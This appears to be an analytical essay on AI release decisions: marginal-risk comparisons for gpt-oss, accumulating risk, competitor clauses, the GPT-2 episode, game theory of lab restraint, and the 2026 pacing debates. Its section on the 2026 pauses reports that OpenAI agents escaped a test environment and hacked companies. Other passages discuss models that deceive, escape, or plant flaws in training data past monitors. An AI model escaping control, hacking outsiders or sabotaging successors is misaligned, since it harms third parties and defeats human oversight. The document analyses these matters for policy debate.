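| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on biology knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
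| Errors in published lab procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written questions on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| Outside biology tests by SecureBio | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Hacking | Worse | Not compared |

In the simulated networks used for the hacking tests, every model failed every task unless it got hints.

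OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training for misuse but didn't do the same for rival open-weight models, so its comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over them. For biology, Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 whose refusals had been removed, as an upper limit on what an attacker could get by tricking the public version. Real attackers would usually get less from o3, so gpt-oss could still have added risk even though it did slightly worse than this version.

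OpenAI justified the release with two findings in *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). First, its internal safety group concluded that even the retrained model fell short of "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's policy requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches that level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. Second, on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk but would not significantly advance what open models could do.

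The second finding depended on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI's follow-up tests found that both were competitive with gpt-oss. The marginal risk of gpt-oss had fallen, with no change in its capabilities, because two other companies had published the weights of competitive models.

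Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the approach is "based on a moving target" and left to the company's own judgement, without external oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations, and that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss have appeared without its safeguards. The complaint about oversight is partly fair. OpenAI asked outside experts to review its methods and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent, but the experts could not stop the release.

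OpenAI made the comparison because it could do so little after publication. Wallace and colleagues write that this led them to give more weight than in earlier releases to how much a model would add to existing technology. That is a good reason to measure marginal risk, but it also makes a mistake in the measurement more serious, since OpenAI couldn't withdraw the model. The "High" threshold partly answers the complaint about a moving target, because it doesn't rise when a competitor releases a model.

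### How small additions accumulate

Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that a series of open releases could raise dangerous abilities to a high or critical level without any single release being a clear jump. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that risk can grow substantially even if each release looks acceptable compared with the last.

If a rule lets every release add up to 5% to the risk left by the one before, twenty releases can raise the total to 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65 times the original, without any developer breaking the rule. The permitted increase also grows, from 5% of the original risk for the first release to 12.6% for the twentieth, because each 5% is calculated on a larger total. A developer that publishes often can raise the baseline for its own next model.

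*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a slippery slope. The usual remedy, which the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* also favours, is to decide first how much total risk is tolerable and keep that limit fixed. A limit of one and a half times the original risk would allow eight releases but not a ninth.

A limit on the total risk from all releases is fairly hard to apply. It restricts the ninth developer because of what the first eight released, which gives everyone a reason to publish early. It also requires an estimate of the total, when even comparing two models is difficult. In practice, developers use limits on what an individual model can do. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* suggests keeping open-weight models well below the level of human experts, for instance halfway to it, as a margin of safety. Tse and colleagues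 would suspend any release that crosses a "red line", and have developers review periodically whether accumulated risk calls for a different threshold. Such limits stay the same when a rival publishes a model. But if a model above the limit is already online, the next developer to respect the limit may prevent very little harm.

Defenders of open models reply that the baseline risk can also fall. If each release raised the risk by 5% and better defences then cut the new total by 5%, the risk after twenty releases would be about 5% lower than at the start. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that security firms, banks, online platforms and suppliers of dangerous materials can all block harm that a model's own safeguards miss. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and software makers can use AI to find and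 fix flaws. The article reported little evidence that open models had materially increased catastrophic risk.

Defences may not keep pace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence on how well most of these measures work against AI-enabled threats, and described the known funding for them as small compared with investment in AI. AI Frontiers wrote in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages", but that is no longer a safe assumption for hacking. A developer can credit its release only with the defences that the release makes possible, since the others would have been developed anyway.

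### Competitor clauses

Some developers have written this reasoning into their safety policies as a competitor clause, which lets them relax their safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them. OpenAI added one to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, under the heading "Marginal risk". If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI writes, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that this line had drawn criticism.

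To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival's release has happened, acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully raise overall risk. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also reports this last condition. These conditions do restrict OpenAI, but the minimum they set depends on the least careful competitor. If that competitor has almost no safeguards, being more protective requires very little. The condition on overall risk also has the accumulation problem, because each adjustment in a long series could pass it even if together they raised risk meaningfully.

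Anthropic's policy had a similar clause in 2025. If a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because doing so would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has a separate appendix of commitments related to competitors. It also requires regular Risk Reports. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these reports cover both marginal and overall risk and explain why the company is going ahead. Readers can therefore see whether Anthropic thinks the overall risk is too high even when its own share is small.

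Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was looser in its February 2025 version. The company wrote that it might adopt the framework's measures only if other developers adopted similar ones. It did not tie this condition to a particular event or set a minimum for the safeguards that would remain.

Meta built the baseline into its thresholds instead. Under its Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, a model reaches the top risk level, at which Meta would stop development, only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model that only matches what other tools allow doesn't reach that level, so Meta doesn't have to relax any safeguards or announce an exception. OpenAI's approach is easier for outsiders to check because OpenAI has to say when it uses its clause.

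### Whether small additions matter

The highest stakes are in biology. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 expected deaths a year, though he is very uncertain. Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thinks such models would raise the yearly chance of one by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total requires an increase about three times as large, or some much deadlier pandemics.

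Greenblatt compares against a world with no open-weight models past the threshold, in which closed models have good safeguards. His figure of 100,000 deaths therefore covers all such open-weight models together, and the first to cross the threshold would account for many more of those deaths than the tenth. The tenth developer could accept his estimate and still say truthfully that its own release adds little. That developer is in the same position as each of Parfit's two gunmen, except that more than two parties are involved.

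Greenblatt nevertheless thinks the benefits of such releases probably outweigh the deaths. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies study how to keep AI under control, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and thinks AI might kill about 20% of humanity in expectation, or around 1.6 billion people. Reducing that expected toll by one part in 16,000 would save as many lives as a year of the releases would take. His conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on whether open weights reduce the larger risk at all. Greenblatt grants that they might also speed up AI development, and one commenter replied that safety researchers had hardly used DeepSeek's largest open models. He thinks the releases would do more harm than good if they didn't benefit safety.

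He calls them "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, and he campaigns neither for nor against them. He would rather press companies to remove dangerous virology from the training data, which he guesses could cut the risk by half or two-thirds, and to support DNA screening, which he thinks could remove most of the risk at this level of ability. OpenAI's experience suggests that removing only part of the material may not do much. It roughly halved some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data, and the model did about as well on biology tests as a similar one trained without that reduction.

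The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, is less alarmed because he expects the damage to come gradually enough for governments to react. He predicts that criminals will use open-weight models for hacking, and that governments will step in after some billions of dollars in losses, long before the internet collapses. He notes that most bioterrorists are ineffective, and that the median attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He expects AI to make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and he thinks a first small AI-assisted attack would be enough to bring on a ban. He also expects closed models to stay about six months ahead, which would leave some time to prepare. He would therefore save political effort for dangers that give no warning, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI.

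The median is of little use for judging Greenblatt's estimate, though, because almost all of his expected deaths come from rare pandemics. A type of attack that usually kills nobody can still have a very high average death toll. Alexander thinks the strongest counterargument to his own view is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that there may be no attempted attacks between the twofold and the thousandfold stage. He answers that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that the hacking alone should get people's attention.

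A ban after the first attack also wouldn't remove the weights already online. Alexander's plan is safest if no open-weight model published by then, including the one used in the attack, is capable enough to help with a much worse attack.

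## Whether one lab's restraint changes what others do

The argument assumes that other developers will go ahead whatever one lab decides. But a lab that holds a model back may set an example that others follow, or it may provoke them into building the model themselves. People have attributed both effects to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019.

### GPT-2 and its replications

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version less than a tenth that size. It feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. OpenAI knew other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped a delay would limit who did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. It published larger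 versions over the following months and the full model in November.

Within days of the announcement, Howard (2019) estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that a copy would cost $50,000 to $100,000 to train and would probably take another organisation at least a couple of months. He welcomed the extra time but didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model.

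Connor Leahy, a student, trained a model of the same size on computers that Google lent to researchers, and said he would publish it on July 1. Before that date, he posted 11,000 words explaining his reasons and asked people to change his mind. He still planned to publish after talking for an hour with Clark and two of his OpenAI colleagues, but Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, persuaded him not to. Leahy concluded that someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before then.

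Leahy's model also turned out to be weak. *Addendum* (Leahy, 2019) reports that it scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29 on three standard tests where lower is better, compared with 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51 for GPT-2. Leahy doubted that it was even as dangerous as the small version OpenAI had already released. He later called his decision to withhold it mostly symbolic and meant as a sign of cooperation. OpenAI's example had helped persuade him to hold the model back, but he gave up very little by doing so.

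That August, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published a successful replication of GPT-2 in *OpenGPT-2*. Two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling had trained the model, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They adapted the code of another text generator, Grover, and rebuilt OpenAI's training data from links posted on Reddit. On most tests, their model scored about as well as GPT-2.

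The two students who replicated GPT-2 defended publication with a version of "someone else will release it anyway". They wrote that an "overwhelming number" of people could do what they had done and that "our replication efforts are not unique". They added that large language models were the best tool for countering machine-written text, so publishing one would help defenders. Their replication is good evidence that others could replicate GPT-2, but weaker evidence that others would publish the result, since Leahy thought he knew how to fix his model and had just decided not to.

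### Clark's verdict five years later

Clark reviewed the episode in *Import AI 375* in 2024. Every misuse that OpenAI had predicted happened, he wrote, but "mostly happened with significantly better AI systems that came out far later", and so far the effects had been less serious than he had expected. Probably the most disruptive use was generating low-grade content to make money online, which OpenAI hadn't listed. He thought the team had erred by imagining what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the same skills and budget. In practice, misuse spread once products like ChatGPT had made the technology easy for anyone to use. He also thought OpenAI had done too few experiments. It had compared synthetic news articles with real ones, but had run no experiments to support its warning about impersonation.

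Clark is more tentative about how other developers reacted. He thinks the slow release spurred people to build and publish models of the same class, including Salesforce's CTRL, OpenGPT-2 and Grover. He suspects there would have been fewer replications if OpenAI had simply published GPT-2, because fewer people would have wanted to "prove us wrong".

There is some evidence for this suspicion. Gokaslan and colleagues say they built their model because OpenAI hadn't released its largest one. But they may just have wanted a model to work with, and could have downloaded OpenAI's if it had been published. Grover came from a research project on defending against machine-written fake news, so its makers had a separate reason to build it. Howard suggests another cause, OpenAI's announcement. He argues that the hard part of developing a technology is usually showing that it can be done, and the announcement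 did that with or without the weights.

Clark offers none of the evidence that would help separate these explanations. Dated records could show that a team had reserved its computers or written its first code before February 2019, in which case OpenAI's decision can't have provoked the project. The teams could say whether they would have carried on if OpenAI had published. Researchers could also count the replications of similar models that were released immediately. If those models attracted just as many, withholding wasn't the cause.

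Even if he is right, more replications don't necessarily mean more harm. Withholding the full model can't have made one public any sooner, because if OpenAI had published it in February, anyone could have used it six months before the Brown students released theirs. At most, withholding it could have left more teams with the skills to build the next model.

Clark's point about cost is stronger. He starts from a public guess that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, and his "napkin math" puts the 2024 cost at $250. He doubles both figures to be conservative. With or without the doubling, the cost fell 200-fold in five years, halving about every eight months. He writes that "you cannot control a technology which gets more than a hundred times cheaper" in half a decade. The figures are rough, but they would have to be very wrong to change his conclusion that withholding a model only delays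 others. However, they apply to a fixed level of ability. A new frontier model is still expensive, so only a few rivals can match it at first, and the effect of one lab's restraint depends on how those few react.

The episode also changed Clark's politics. By 2024 he disagreed with proposals to license AI developers, make large open models harder to deploy, or pause AI development worldwide. He thought that governments rarely give back powers and that the proposals' supporters underestimated the backlash. He still wanted governments to monitor AI, and accepted that significant regulation might be necessary if the technology kept scaling. In July 2026 he signed a statement asking the US government to help develop ways to slow AI development.

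### Two games

Whether restraint can spread depends on what each lab would gain by releasing a model while the other labs hold theirs back. Game theory has a standard model for each of the two main possibilities. In the tables below, two labs each choose whether to hold a model back or release it. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to lab A, and the second is its value to lab B, counting profit, safety and anything else they care about.

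In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by releasing, whatever the other does:

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Lab A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by holding back if lab B holds back, and 1 or 0 respectively if B releases. B faces the same payoffs, so both release and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back. A lab in this position can truthfully say that its rival will release anyway, but it would also release if it knew that its rival would not, so the rival's release isn't its real reason.

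In an assurance game, each lab prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too:

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A releases** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here A's best choice depends on q, the probability it assigns to B holding back. Holding back is worth 4q to A and releasing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so A should hold back only if q is above two-thirds. If each lab thinks the other is 60% likely to hold back, both release and each gets 2 instead of 4. Both will then feel that their pessimism was justified, although it caused the releases.

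More labs make this harder. If A needs all four rivals to hold back, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all four do is 66%, just short of what A requires. But a lab that waits can still release its model later, so it may lose only some time. If being the only one to hold back is worth 1.5 to A instead of 0, A should hold back whenever the chance that its rivals all do the same is above one-third.

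### The pauses of 2026

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the leading labs as caught in the first game, because AI may be safer if everyone slows down but any lab that slows down alone risks defeat. That is true in both games, which differ in whether a lab would still want to race if all its rivals had stopped.

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of *Transformer*, thinks its main purpose was to show that the American companies might all stop if the others did (quoted by Alexander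 (2026) in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*). If so, their situation would be an assurance game. But the statement doesn't promise that anyone will stop, and most of the employees who signed it can't commit their companies to anything.

Later events are at least consistent with Hashim's reading. That same July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that by August the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's xAI publicly agreed the same day (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*), though Nvidia's Jensen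 Huang had already opposed slowing down. OpenAI's Sam Altman accepted that the shift towards safety would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Later that month Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

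It is hard to show that any of these labs acted because another had. OpenAI paused after its own security breach and shelved the model because of its own tests. At a staff meeting before Amodei's essay appeared, Altman had also raised the idea of a joint pause with rivals (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The July breach alarmed several labs at once, which could explain why they began to say similar things.

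On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced restraints that Anthropic was adopting alone. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and the security of its weights. It had also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research into more capable ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that no security incident had prompted the training delay.

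Amodei expects such steps to spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and "almost without fail" those companies become more interested in the practice. He is well placed to observe this, but he also has an interest in people believing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, approves of the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want the job. His larger objection is that Anthropic, by competing to build the strongest model, draws others into racing for capability as well as safety.

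OpenAI published its own proposal for shared safety standards, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's essay, so it was probably not a response to Anthropic's delay. By early December it was too soon to tell whether any rival would match the delay.

The cost to Anthropic may have been small. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but if investors don't punish a lab for holding back alone, labs' situation looks less like a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic may also have held back less than it sounds. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

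### How much delay one lab can cause

Alexander doubts that a lab can achieve much by stopping alone. He thinks removing any one company would slow AI progress by less than 10%, and only if the company kept its staff and computers idle. He thinks both would more likely go to its competitors, so progress would speed up and the most safety-conscious lab would lose its influence. He would rather each lab say publicly that it supports a coordinated slowdown and would join a voluntary one if all its competitors did. This is a sensible strategy in an assurance game because it raises everyone's estimate of q without leaving any lab behind.

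The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept applying it to each new model.

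Amodei also wants a law that would make frontier companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delay would be this short because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind the new one.

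| Restraint | Who would wait | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Anthropic | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait after each model | Anthropic, as an experiment | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research (Lifland); 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait after each model | All frontier companies, under Amodei's proposal | 126 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
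| 60- to 90-day wait after each model | All frontier companies, under Amodei's proposal | About 2 months to fully automated AI research (Lifland) |

The 126-day delay comes from a wait that recurs with every model, and it refers to a later milestone than the 3-day one, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much more the labs can achieve together than alone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is hopelessly short in any case. He supposes six more generations of Anthropic's models might be enough to reach a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total twelve weeks.

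All these estimates concern how fast labs develop AI, not whether they release it. A lab can withhold a finished model without slowing its research, or delay training while still selling its existing models. Withholding a model's weights could also keep them from someone who wants to attack a hospital, regardless of when superintelligence arrives. A developer therefore can't cite the 2 to 3 days, or Alexander's 10%, as evidence that withholding a model from the public would change nothing.

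### Withheld models that labs still use

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their companies can safely release their most capable internal models, according to an Axios report that Parekh (2026) discusses in *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*. The labs might keep such models for their own research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objects to this in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), arguing that a lab that doesn't trust a model enough to release it should trust it even less to build its successor. For example, monitors that can't catch the model helping a customer make a bioweapon are unlikely to catch it planting flaws in the next model's training data.

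Patel would bar labs from using a model to build new ones until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. A lab could take as long as it wanted on safeguards before the release, and the public version could refuse to do frontier AI research. Without such a rule, he expects the gap between internal and public models to grow, because preparing a release slows a lab's research, and the first lab to reach superintelligence stands to earn far more than it would from selling today's models.

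Patel's argument works better for some dangers than for others. If a lab fears that its model will deceive people or escape, keeping it inside the company does little to reduce the risk. But a model that behaves well for the lab's own staff could still be dangerous when released to millions of people, some of whom will try to get past its safeguards. Anthropic said it paused releases because its misuse filters were weak, and Patel's argument fits that kind of pause least well. His rule would also give a lab a new reason to release a model, since if it withheld the model, the lab couldn't use it either.

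Withholding a model from customers does little to slow the race if the lab goes on using it. Rivals can't see what a lab is doing internally with an unreleased model, so its restraint gives them little assurance. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who get roughly the same access as an employee and may publish their findings. If other labs did the same, each would have better grounds for believing the others.

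### Antitrust law

The obvious solution to an assurance game is for the players to agree to hold back together. But competition law restricts agreements among rivals that limit what they sell, and an agreement not to release models could look like one. In his September essay, Amodei therefore proposed that the government mediate voluntary standards among the labs, and asked in a footnote for an antitrust waiver.

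Critics don't trust the request. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and think that labs could hold safety talks under a different structure. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. A joint pause can protect the leader's position as well as the public, and outsiders may struggle to tell which the labs intended.

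Alexander thinks labs should declare their support for a coordinated slowdown even if they risk an antitrust suit. A law that bound every American lab would remove the need for them to agree among themselves, and Hashim thinks it would solve the domestic problem fairly easily. But it would not bind Chinese developers, and he thinks restraining them would require a treaty between the American and Chinese governments, along with technology to check that neither was secretly training a larger model than the treaty allowed.
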